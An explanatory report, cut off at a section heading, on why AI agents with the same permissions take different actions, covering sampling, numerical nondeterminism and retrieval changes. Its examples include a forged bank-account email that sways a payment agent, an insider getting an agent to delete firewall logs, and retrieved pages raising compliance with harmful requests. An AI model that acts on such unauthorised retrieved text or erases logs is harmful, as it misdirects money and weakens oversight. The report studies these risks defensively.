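# Why AI agents with the same permissions make different decisions when the content they retrieve changes

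## What do permissions settle, and what do they leave to the model?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads and writes text. The software carries out some of what the model writes as operations on other systems, such as searching a mailbox or making a payment, and returns the results as more text. People now use agents to change code, answer customers and process invoices, and the number of operations available to agents has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026 for a single connection standard, the Model Context Protocol.

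An organisation that connects an agent to its systems sets permissions, which are rules about which operations an identity may perform on which resources. Software outside the model enforces these rules. Permissions determine which actions can succeed, but they usually allow more than one, and the model chooses among those based on the text in its context. Two runs of the same agent, with the same permissions and user request, can therefore end in different actions because a search in one run returned a document that never came up in the other.

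### One turn of the loop

1. The software assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model receives for one decision. It includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the history so far, descriptions of the available tools, and *retrieved content*: text that came in during the task through a search, a file, an email, a web page or another tool.
2. The model writes a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments (for a payment: which supplier, how much, to which account). If it writes a final answer instead, the loop stops there.
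3. A permission check compares the call with the rules and allows or refuses it.
4. If the check allows the call, the tool runs.
5. The result joins the context, and the software calls the model again.

In GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, each pass is one call to the model. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, the model receives the full history every time: the system prompt, the user message, and all earlier tool calls and results. Anthropic describes the loop behind its coding agent, Claude Code, similarly. An email that the agent opened on its second pass is therefore still part of the input on its ninth, unless the software has trimmed the history, so it can affect decisions unrelated to the search that found it.

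Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary from run to run, write the loop as

$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1}.$$

Here $S_r$ is the state at round $r$, which consists of the user's goal, the conversation, memory and retrieved material, the available tools, and the condition of outside systems. The software builds a context from that state, the model generates the output $Y_r$, and the software parses the output into an action $A_r$. The outside systems return an observation $O_r$, which goes into the next state. The observation depends on both the action and the condition of the outside systems at that moment, so the same mailbox search can give different results on Monday and Tuesday.

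The permission check belongs between $A_r$ and $O_r$, outside the model. Surapani and colleagues write that "the model proposes". The surrounding system must still establish who is acting, decide whether to authorise the call, and enforce that decision. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, goes further, treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything executes it.

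### A set and a distribution

Call the set of operations that the rules allow $G$, and call the context $c$. The model's side of the matter is then a list of *action probabilities* $p(a \mid c)$, the chance that it picks action $a$ given that context. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) sets up a similar contrast. There the model's output, whether prose or tool call, has a probability conditional on the user's prompt, the external context and the available tools, while the access decision is a plain yes or no. If the permission check works, then

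$$\Pr(a \text{ takes effect} \mid c) = \begin{cases} p(a \mid c) & \text{if } a \in G, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The rules cut off everything outside $G$. How the probability splits among the members of $G$ depends on the model and the context, and a new document changes $c$ while leaving $G$ exactly as it was. (The probabilities come mostly from sampling, the random draw by which the software usually selects each piece of the model's output. With sampling switched off, one action gets probability 1, more or less, and a changed context can still move that 1 to a different action.)

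Hydari and Iqbal's running example is a customer-support agent with tools for looking up a customer, checking whether a refund is due, issuing credit and escalating to a person. Given the same customer message, the agent may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account first in another, and recommend escalation in a third. A permission rule that allows all three actions doesn't determine which one the agent takes.

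Whole plans have the same slack. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, imagine an agent that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally, or it can retrieve a broader dataset and send that to a hosted analysis service, and either way the report is good enough. Zhou and Zhang want a plan $\pi$ whose required permissions $A(\pi)$ fit inside the permissions currently available:

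$$A(\pi) \subseteq G.$$

If both plans meet this condition, it does not rank them. Zhou and Zhang want the choice to depend on how much access and disclosure each plan requires, what it costs, and how much effort the user must make. That is sensible, but a permission system does not contain this rule for choosing unless somebody adds it.

Two established schemes for defining $G$ are role-based and attribute-based access control. Under role-based access control, an administrator gives each user one or more roles, and each role carries privileges, so a new clerk gets a clerk's access without needing an individual list of permissions. According to NIST's *Role Based Access Control* page, David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised the scheme in 1992, and it became an American national standard in 2004. Attribute-based access control, which Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) defined for US federal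 agencies, checks attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a policy. For example, a role can carry the right to make payments, and an attribute rule can add that the payee must be on a list and the amount must stay under a limit. Both schemes either allow or deny a request. They don't ordinarily include a field for what the caller read just before making the request, though a designer could add one. Enforcing the rules also doesn't settle what they should be, a question that *AC4A* (2026), a framework that attaches an agent's permissions to resources rather than tool calls, explicitly leaves open.

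$G$ and $p$ are this cleanly separated only while the check is a fixed rule. In some products, a language model also makes the permission decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a comparison of five commercial agents by Michael and Roesner, who found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approvals and automated decisions by a language model. *MetaPermit* (2026) warns that when a model decides, similar tasks can get different policies and decisions can vary across runs. In that case, $G$ itself is uncertain. Permissions can also depend on a product's settings. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has three (ask for approval, approve for me, full access), and *AuthorityLens* (2026) measures authority separately for each setting because the same product can give very different powers under each. A comparison between two runs "with the same permissions" therefore has to hold both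 the setting and the rule fixed.

### An invoice and an email

A hypothetical firm uses an agent in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers' invoices. The agent may read mail and files, pay approved suppliers up to 5,000 euros, and consult a person. The payment rule checks that the supplier is on the approved list and that the amount is within the limit, but it does not check the bank account number.

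A user asks the agent to pay a supplier's invoice for 3,200 euros. In one run, the agent finds the invoice and the supplier's record, which includes an account number. In another run, with the same request and permissions, its mailbox search also returns an email whose sender says the supplier has changed bank accounts and gives a new number. The agent's permissions allow it to pay the account on file, pay the new account, or ask someone.

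| Action | Permission check | Chance without the email | Chance with the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the account on file | allowed | 95% | 50% |
| Pay the new account | allowed | 0% | 20% |
| Ask a person | allowed | 5% | 30% |

The percentages, like the firm, are invented, and only illustrate a change in $p$ with no change in $G$. The probability without the email is zero because no new account number exists anywhere in the context, so the agent has nothing to put in that argument of the tool call unless it makes up a number. The email changes the odds among existing options and also supplies the account number needed for an option that the agent could not take before, even though its permissions had always allowed it.

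The agent may not have the facts needed to tell whether the change is for the better. Suppliers do change banks, and a payment to the account on file may then fail, but fraudsters also write emails like this one. In the table, the email makes the agent more likely to ask a person, which most firms would welcome, but also more likely to send 3,200 euros to a stranger.

### Relevance and authority

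The agent's choice should depend on what it reads. Dehghantanha explains that software adds retrieved text to the context to ground the model's answers. The accounts-payable agent cannot know the amount without opening the invoice. If the supplier writes that it sent the same invoice twice by mistake, the agent should pay once. An agent whose action probabilities did not change with the contents of the mailbox would pay both copies.

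The firm needs each piece of content to affect the right choices. Zhou and Zhang point out that information can influence a decision without granting authority. This report uses *source authority* to mean a source's standing to settle a particular choice, which is separate from whether the source is relevant to that choice or true. In their example, a user permits an agent to send a summary to a partner's contact. A trusted directory identifies that contact as Alice, and a retrieved document contains a request to copy in Bob as well. Both texts are relevant to the task, but the directory is only evidence of who the permitted recipient is, while copying in Bob would be a disclosure the user never permitted.

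The email about the bank account is relevant to the account number, but in the invented firm only the supplier register, or the employee who maintains it, has the authority to set that number. This is true even if the email is honest, because being honest doesn't give it authority. Even when the register is out of date, it determines where the money goes until the right person corrects it. A source can have authority over one choice and not another, so the firm might let the same email determine which reference number to print on the transfer. A firm can also grant authority in advance. Zhou and Zhang mention a workflow in which an agent may take instructions from a manager's task list, within a bounded set of actions.

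Relevance tests do not catch the problem. Zhou and Zhang note that Task Shield, a defence that checks whether a step contributes to the user's task, tests relevance but does not independently grant authority. A payment to the supplier's new account would pass because it contributes to paying the supplier. Restricting the form of the answer does not help much either. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". Although the reply carries hardly any information, it can still cause confidential data to leave the organisation, so the system has to check that this source is allowed to give that approval.

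The bank-account email is in one respect harder to handle than the request to copy in Bob. Copying in Bob expands what the user permitted, and Zhou and Zhang want any such expansion to come from a source with the authority to make it. Paying the new account looks like an ordinary choice within the existing permission, because the firm's payment rule didn't mention account numbers. The permission records therefore won't show an expansion, even if the email is forged and the money goes to someone the firm never meant to pay.

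Surapani and colleagues say a fuller authorisation check should establish whether the content behind a proposed call "is entitled to invoke it". The check would use two separate records, one of who delegated authority to whom and one of where content came from and where it can flow (its *provenance*). A mailbox appears in both, because the agent needs authority to read it and because it contains text that outsiders wrote.

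The remaining disagreement is over whether the model or a rule outside it should weigh a source's authority. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre with five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises that agents should consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions. If the model does this, a source's authority influences $p(a \mid c)$, perhaps strongly, but doesn't guarantee what the agent will do. Zhou and Zhang want the system to retain the provenance and authorised role of each piece of evidence, which would let a rule outside the model refuse the payment. One of the agencies' scenarios shows why the difference matters. An update agent has broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall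 logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the request comes from outside the privileged IT group.

### Identical prompts, different actions

In a passage on accountability in the joint guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May 2026, six government agencies write that agents may take different actions even when prompts appear identical. They attribute this to stochastic model behaviour, variations in context windows (the text the model has available for a decision), and dynamic environmental inputs. They write that these differences make it harder to reproduce an agent's behaviour and give assurances about it. This is the agencies' considered judgement rather than an experimental finding, and they do not estimate how often actions differ or by how much.

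The word "appear" matters because the user's request is only one part of the context. In the accounts-payable case, that request is identical in both runs, but as Hydari and Iqbal point out, a run with different retrieved material does not repeat the model call under the same conditions. The agencies' three causes also overlap in practice. A new email in the mailbox is a change in the environment, but it affects the decision only when a search brings it into the context. Replaying the run with a copy of the mailbox and exactly the same context leaves only one of the three causes, the randomness in the model.

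## Why can an agent act differently on identical input?

Even with the same context, the accounts-payable agent might pay the account on file in one replay and ask a person in the next. Most of this variation comes from a random draw deliberately built into the software. Some comes from rounding in the model's arithmetic, which can change with the number of other requests on the server. The variation from rounding remains after a developer switches the random draw off.

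### The random draw

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed list. At each position the model calculates a score for every token on the list. The *softmax* formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software then selects a token, adds it to the context and runs the model again. For an option $i$ with score $z_i$, the formula is

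$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. The *temperature* $T$ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores.

The effect is easier to see with whole actions than with tokens, although this is a simplification. Suppose the context contains the account on file and one other account number. The model gives a score of 2.0 to paying the account on file, 1.0 to asking a person and −1.0 to paying the other account. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48. Dividing each by that total gives the middle column of percentages below.

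| Action | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the account on file | 2.0 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| Ask a person | 1.0 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| Pay the other account | −1.0 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% |

If the agent made this decision 1,000 times on identical input at temperature 1, it would send about 35 payments to the other account. The ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their scores, divided by the temperature, $T$. Paying the account on file is about 20 times as likely as paying the other one at temperature 1, about 400 times as likely at 0.5, and only 4.5 times as likely at 2.

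Softmax never returns an exact zero, so the 0% in the earlier invoice table was a very small probability. Developers can exclude such unlikely options. *Top-p* sampling, which Hydari and Iqbal describe alongside temperature, keeps the most probable options until their combined probability reaches a chosen level and discards the rest. With the level at 90% and temperature at 1, it keeps the first two actions in the table, which have probabilities of 73.1% and 26.9%, and discards the payment to the other account. *Top-k* sampling instead keeps a fixed number of the most probable options.

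Real agents don't score whole actions. The probability of writing a particular tool call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

$$p(o_1, \dots, o_L \mid c) = \prod_{n=1}^{L} p(o_n \mid c, o_1, \dots, o_{n-1}).$$

The agent may therefore choose between paying and asking at the first token of the tool's name, and choose the account at the first digits where the two numbers differ. Temperature acts at each of these points separately, so halving it in a real agent would not reproduce the table exactly. Many models also write out reasoning before the call, and each token of that reasoning can also be sampled. In a standard model, the calculation runs through the same layers in the same order, and the randomness enters when the software selects a token. Hydari and Iqbal caution against picturing a network that randomly explores different lines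 of thought inside itself.

The draw is repeatable in principle, because computers usually produce "random" numbers with a deterministic procedure that starts from a *seed*, and the same seed gives the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal prove this by induction. If two copies of a model have equal contexts, they calculate equal probabilities. Equal random numbers then select the same token, and adding it leaves the contexts equal again. The proof holds only if the scores are exactly the same in both copies, and on a shared server they often aren't.

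### Why temperature zero does not guarantee repetition

The softmax formula has no value at $T = 0$, because it would divide by zero. Software usually treats the setting as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call *greedy decoding*. With the scores in the table, the agent would then pay the account on file in every replay. (If the wrong account had the highest score, it would pay that one in every replay.)

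For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, sending the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

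The differences start with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 leaves 1,230 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different results.

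In ordinary text generation, the order of additions changes mainly because of changes in the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic, called *kernels*, split up long sums differently for different batch sizes, so a request sent at a busy hour can go through its additions in a different order from the same request at night. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that other users' text does not leak into the calculation. The other requests affect only how the kernels group the sums. Another common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor finish their work at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab shows that this can't be the main cause. When it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor, every result matched to the last bit.

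Changes this small rarely alter the selected token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen model's top-scoring token at 32,640 positions when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top-scoring token changed at 62 positions, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 1,405 positions where the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart. Running each text alone a second time changed nothing, which is good evidence that batching caused the changes.

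Greedy decoding is especially sensitive to such near-ties. If paying scores 1.52 and asking scores 1.50, a shift of 0.03 in the difference toward asking reverses their order, and at temperature zero the agent goes from always paying to always asking. At temperature 1, the same shift changes the probabilities by less than one percentage point. With the table's scores of 2.0 and 1.0, it would not change the greedy choice. Near-ties plausibly arise in the borderline cases where a firm would most like to know what its agent will do. However, the experiment measured positions in ordinary text, not payment decisions.

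A developer can also test for this problem and miss it, because it can depend on text length and batch size. In one configuration, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no numerical disturbance at any tested batch size with 512-token texts. With 384-token texts, batches of 8 and 16 disturbed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of all positions, while a batch of 32 disturbed none. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Yuan et al. found that responses can also change significantly with the number and version of graphics processors. The effects were largest in reasoning models, where rounding differences in early tokens can lead to a different chain of thought.

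### The cost of exact repetition

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is a set of *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. On one graphics processor, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel.

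Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a faster version for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Its average slowdown was 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for the 42-second version. In 50 trials with varied batching, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in a single test, while the deterministic mode produced only one distinct output per test.

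SGLang's deterministic mode also works at temperatures above zero. It adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each candidate token's score and picks the token with the highest total, which selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. It calculates the random numbers from a seed attached to the request, so the same input and seed give the same choice. At its release, the mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only part of the network. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

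Making output repeatable for one user can also slow it down for users who didn't ask for repeatability. Gond and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, measured SGLang with eleven simultaneous requests. In normal mode it generated 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven requests needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second.

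LLM-42, their alternative, lets the server generate tokens the fast way, then checks them if the request needs repeatability. To check them, the same model recalculates recent tokens in a fixed-size window, so the additions always follow the same order. The system keeps the tokens that match, replaces the first one that doesn't, discards everything after it and continues from there. For these requests, the server sends only checked tokens, so an agent would not act on a token that the system later withdrew. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens a second. In another test, more than half of the requests needed no correction. Gond and colleagues tested the system on one 8-billion-parameter model, so it is uncertain how much it would slow down much larger models.

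More precise arithmetic also helps. Yuan and co-authors propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16-bit numbers to save memory but does all calculations in 32-bit. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty repeated their batching test in three number formats, they counted 320 changed tokens in bfloat16 (a common 16-bit format), 45 in the more precise float16, and none in 32-bit.

They also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning small models with a penalty whenever the top two scores came too close together. On a set of school mathematics problems, this reduced the share of generated answers that differed between batch sizes from 53.8% to 38.1%, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Flips became less frequent, but the remaining ones happened at the same score gaps as before.

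A company that runs its own model can choose among these methods, but a customer of a hosted model depends on the provider, which may batch requests, change hardware or update the model without the customer's knowledge. Hydari and Iqbal note that, for this reason, some commercial services accept a seed but promise only to try to reproduce the same output.

### How small differences grow

One changed token alters the context for all the tokens after it. Gond and colleagues generated 512-token answers with each request alone on the server, and then again with other requests arriving. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. But after the first mismatch, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before the second mismatch.

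Differences in wording exaggerate differences in behaviour, since "Queens, New York" and "New York City" can both be correct answers. A tool call leaves less room for harmless variation. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a data agent asks a database for customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries differ by a few tokens but can return different customers, which can change what the agent does next.

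Suppose an agent takes ten steps and has a 2% chance at each one of deviating from its usual course. The chance of at least one deviation in $n$ steps is one minus the chance of none:

$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.98^{10} \approx 18.3\%.$$

If an agent has a 2% chance of deviating at each step, the chance that it deviates at least once in 50 steps is 63.6%. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent and equal. After a first deviation they almost certainly aren't, because the agent is working from a different context. That doesn't affect the chance of a first deviation, since $p$ only has to be the chance of deviating at each step if the agent hasn't deviated yet. If $p$ varies between steps, the chance of at least one deviation is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. Over ten steps, with 6% at each of the first two and 1% at each of the other eight, the average is still 2% and the chance of at least one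 deviation is 18.5%, but most first deviations come in the first two steps.

A deviation can be harmless or even an improvement, such as when the agent checks the supplier register an extra time. The formula also doesn't show whether the agent later returns to its usual course.

The same formula applies to repeated runs of a single decision, where independence is a better assumption. Given the 3.5% chance that the agent pays the other account, a developer who runs the decision 20 times has a 51% chance of seeing at least one such payment, and would miss the problem about half the time.

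### Measuring consistency across runs

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how often agents diverge. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, producing 1,140 traces (recorded sequences of tool calls). One task was to find Alice's email address and tell her that a meeting had moved. Others were deliberately vague, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. The ten tools were simulated and always gave the same result for the same call, so a changing mailbox or calendar could not cause differences. Every run used temperature 1.0, and without a comparison at temperature zero, the effect of the random draw can't be separated from any numerical effects.

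The first of the two measures, *tool-sequence similarity*, compares only the names of the tools and their order. For two runs with tool sequences $s$ and $s'$, it is

$$1-\frac{d(s,s')}{\max(|s|,|s'|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, and the denominator is the length of the longer sequence. If one run searches the mailbox, reads the supplier register and pays, while another searches and pays, the difference is one deletion and the similarity is $1 - 1/3 = 0.67$. Yagubyan averages this over all 45 pairs among the ten runs.

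*Argument consistency* compares the values the agent puts into its calls across two runs. It matches the runs step by step and treats each call's arguments as a set of pairs, such as "amount: 3,200". The score for each step is the number of pairs the two calls share divided by the number of distinct pairs across both. If the runs call different tools at a step, the score is zero.

The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average tool-sequence similarity of 0.87, but varied more in the arguments they gave those tools, where consistency averaged 0.69. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest tool-sequence similarity, at 0.71, and GPT-4.1-mini the highest, at 0.92. Vague tasks lowered argument consistency to 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clearer ones. Yagubyan concludes that clearer instructions improve consistency more than changing the model does. That ranking is uncertain because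 it compares two different kinds of effect size, but the effect of vague instructions is substantial.

When two runs diverged, they first did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan takes this as a reason to monitor the first two tool calls. But the runs were short, with about two calls on easy tasks and three on hard ones. If a three-step run were equally likely to first diverge at any step, it would do so within the first two steps two thirds of the time. We can therefore learn little from this result about an agent that takes 30 steps, or about a payment agent whose riskiest call usually comes last.

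The detailed comparisons are imprecise because there were only three or four tasks of each type and ten runs per task. The developers of the six models have since released newer ones, so the averages may not describe current agents. But the broad pattern fits a study by Mehta, Ramesh and Singla (2026), which Yagubyan cites. Their agents answered questions by searching and produced between 2.0 and 4.2 different action sequences per ten runs, compared with between 1.6 and 3.3 for Yagubyan's agents.

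### Is variation in the arguments harmless?

In Yagubyan's study, 77.1% of runs completed their task. The success rate was 90.2% where tool-sequence similarity was at least 0.90 and 61.2% where it was lower. Argument consistency did not correlate with success to a statistically significant degree (the correlation was 0.12). Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is "benign" because much of it is between equivalent choices, such as a differently worded search or "alice" for "Alice" in a lookup that ignores capitalization.

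The conclusion is reasonable for success on these tasks. Many of the arguments that varied were search phrases and message texts, which allow several good answers. The scoring did check important arguments, including the recipient of an email and the date of a meeting, so a message to the wrong person would have counted as a failure. But on at least one of the vague tasks, the benchmark accepted any call to the calendar tool. Argument consistency was lowest on the vague tasks, and lenient scoring there would hide some of the harm that inconsistency might do. A weak correlation across 19 tasks also cannot rule out a rare argument error with serious consequences.

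In the accounts-payable case, the payee's account number is an argument, yet argument consistency can be higher for two runs that pay different accounts than for two that make identical payments. Suppose two runs make the same mailbox search, read the same register entry and pay the same supplier 3,200 euros, but to different accounts. Their tool-sequence similarity is 1.0. The first two steps also score 1.0 for argument consistency. The payment scores 0.5 because the calls share two of four distinct argument-value pairs (supplier and amount), so the average is 0.83. Now suppose two other runs word the mailbox search differently but send identical payments. Their search step scores zero, and their average is 0.67.

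## How does retrieved text change the next action?

Sampling and rounding can change an agent's action even when its context stays the same. In everyday use the context changes too, because agents search collections that people keep adding to. The search software typically selects text that is similar to the query, without checking who wrote it or whether it is true.

### How a passage gets into the context

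Software prepares the firm's documents before the agent searches them. It splits each document into passages, or *chunks*, since whole manuals would fill the context. An *embedding model* then converts each passage into a list of numbers, and texts about similar subjects get similar lists. These lists make up the *index*. When the agent searches, the same model converts the query $q$, and the software calculates how similar it is to each passage $d$. A common measure is

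$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert},$$

where $E$ is the conversion into numbers. The result is at most 1, and a higher value means a closer match. The software returns the $k$ passages with the highest similarity, which engineers call the *top-k*. On large collections, as Dehghantanha describes, it uses an approximate search, which saves time but can miss a close match.

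Long documents get more chances to appear in search results because they are split into more passages. *When More Documents Hurt RAG* (Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar, 2026) describes a chatbot at Wyoming's transportation department. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means adding search results to a model's context. The chatbot's 1,128 documents produced 88,907 passages. Traffic and crash reports made up 1.9% of the documents but 34.8% of the passages. The way software splits a document also affects what each passage contains. If it cuts every 1,000 characters, a new paragraph at the top of a policy moves all the later cuts and can separate a rule from its exception.

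In the accounts-payable case, suppose the agent searches for the supplier's payment details and the software returns three passages. Then the email about the new bank account arrives, and its similarity to the search query is 0.81.

| Passage | Similarity | Rank before the email | Rank after the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier register, with the account on file | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| Email with a new account number | 0.81 | – | 2 |
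| Invoice for 3,200 euros | 0.80 | 2 | 3 |
| Rule that account changes need a phone check | 0.79 | 3 | 4 (left out) |

Adding the email has pushed the policy document out of the agent's context, so the agent now has a new account number but no longer has the rule for dealing with new account numbers. The policy document is still in the store, unedited, and its similarity to the query is still 0.79. A developer who compares the two runs might attribute the whole change to the email's text, although the missing rule could explain part of it.

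If the search had returned four passages, the rule would have stayed in the results until a second email arrived. A firm can also put the rule in the agent's standing instructions, which the software includes regardless of what the search returns.

Subedi and colleagues measured how often useful passages drop out of search results as an index grows. They took 32 questions whose answers were in 16 documents, kept those documents in the index, and added others at random. The search always returned ten passages. When the index grew from 54 documents to all 1,128, the share of needed documents that the search found fell from 97.5% to 75.0%, and the share of returned passages that came from needed documents fell from 75.9% to 28.1%.

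*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls this *rank truncation* and combines it with the chance that a model overlooks a passage in its context:

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \ge 1-\Pr[\text{passage retrieved}]\times\Pr[\text{model uses it}].$$

If the phone-check rule reaches the context in 75% of runs, and the model uses it in 90% of those, the rule has no effect in 32.5% of all runs. The agent might still phone the supplier in some of these for another reason, so we can conclude that it fails in at least 32.5% of runs only if it can't do the right thing without the rule.

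In the table, the old passages kept their similarity scores because the embedding model scores each one separately. BM25, a widely used keyword method, gives rare words more weight, and new documents change which words are rare. Adding a document can therefore change the order of two old ones under BM25, even if the new document doesn't appear in the results. Lionis, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2026), in *Robustness of IR Models to Collection Growth*, merged 171,000 documents about the Covid-19 pandemic with 8.8 million older, general ones. For the Covid queries, a standard measure of ranking quality fell by 22% with BM25 and by 4.8% with RetroMAE, an embedding model. For queries about the general collection, which grew by about 2%, quality barely changed.

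The losses can make an agent's answers less accurate. In *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), one search agent's accuracy fell from 77% to 69% when its collection grew from 100,000 to 1 million documents. The added articles were long, so they contained more accidental keyword matches. *SAG2* (2026) also describes passages dropping out of BM25's top five as background documents accumulate.

However, better search results do not always produce better answers. When Subedi and colleagues restricted searches to the relevant category of documents, the share of retrieved passages from that category rose from 77% to about 86%, but the answers didn't become significantly more accurate. A model can often answer from weaker results as long as they include the necessary passage.

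When an agent searches through an index, a change to the store may also have no effect until the index is updated. *LENS* (2026) tested this by adding documents to a collection without updating the index. Two systems that relied on the index then found about 70 percentage points less of the supporting evidence, while LENS, which searches the files directly, lost less than one point. An agent with an outdated index could keep paying an old account after the firm has corrected its register.

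### From the context to the tool call

How a passage reaches the context can matter. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight models harmful requests together with real, unmodified web pages. They pasted the page into the prompt in one condition and had the model fetch it with a tool in another. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, responses averaged 2.47 with the pasted page and 2.66 with the tool. This is only modest evidence that the route itself has an effect, because the score was higher with the tool for only five of the eight models and the two prompts were worded differently.

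The pages' content had a clearer effect. Even pages that warned against the requested behaviour raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 25% compared with giving the model no page, and the effect was strongest when the page was relevant. All eight models were fairly small (3 to 32 billion parameters), though Nawal and colleagues saw similar patterns in several larger commercial models.

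Inside the model, an operation called *attention* combines information from different parts of the context. At each position in the text, it takes a weighted average of information from that position and those before it. The weights come from a softmax, so they add up to one, and any weight on the email leaves less for the rest of the context. The model repeats this through many layers and ends with a list of numbers $h$ for the last position. Each token on the model's list has its own vector $w_i$, and its score is

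$$z_i = w_i \cdot h.$$

Hydari and Iqbal point out that the vectors $w_i$ stay fixed after training, while $h$ depends on the context. The email changes $h$, which raises the score of the new account's digits. The model doesn't have to learn anything permanently, and without the email in its context it calculates the old scores again.

In the earlier temperature example, paying the account on file scored 2.0, asking a person scored 1.0, and paying another account whose number was in the context scored −1.0. Suppose an email then arrives in which the sender gives that other number as the supplier's new account, and the scores become 1.5, 1.0 and 2.0. At temperature 1, the agent now has a 30.7% chance of paying the account on file, an 18.6% chance of asking a person, and a 50.6% chance of paying the other account.

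| Temperature | Chance of paying the new account without the email | Chance with the email |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| 2 | 12.2% | 41.9% |

At temperature zero, the agent always chooses the account on file before the email arrives and always chooses the new account afterwards. Lowering the temperature therefore makes this agent safer before the email arrives but, if the email is fraudulent, more dangerous afterwards. Removing the randomness does not remove the agent's sensitivity to context, so the two are separate causes of different actions.

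The clearest experimental support comes from exam questions. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 language models on 60 graduate-level economics problems at temperature zero. Each problem had a version with a *red herring*, an extra passage that looked relevant but left the correct answer unchanged. These passages, with a median length of 37 words, lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse.

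Each model answered every version five times. Akimitsu scored consistency as

$$\frac{5-a}{5},$$

where $a$ is the number of times the answer changed from one attempt to the next. The average was between 0.86 and 0.88 in every condition, with or without the red herring. The extra passage made wrong answers more common without making answers noticeably less repeatable. Another language model did the grading, but a second one agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample. An exam answer isn't a payment, so the 12-point figure shouldn't be applied to the accounts-payable agent. The experiment does show that a short passage can shift a model's choice when the random draw is off.

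### Position, length and distraction

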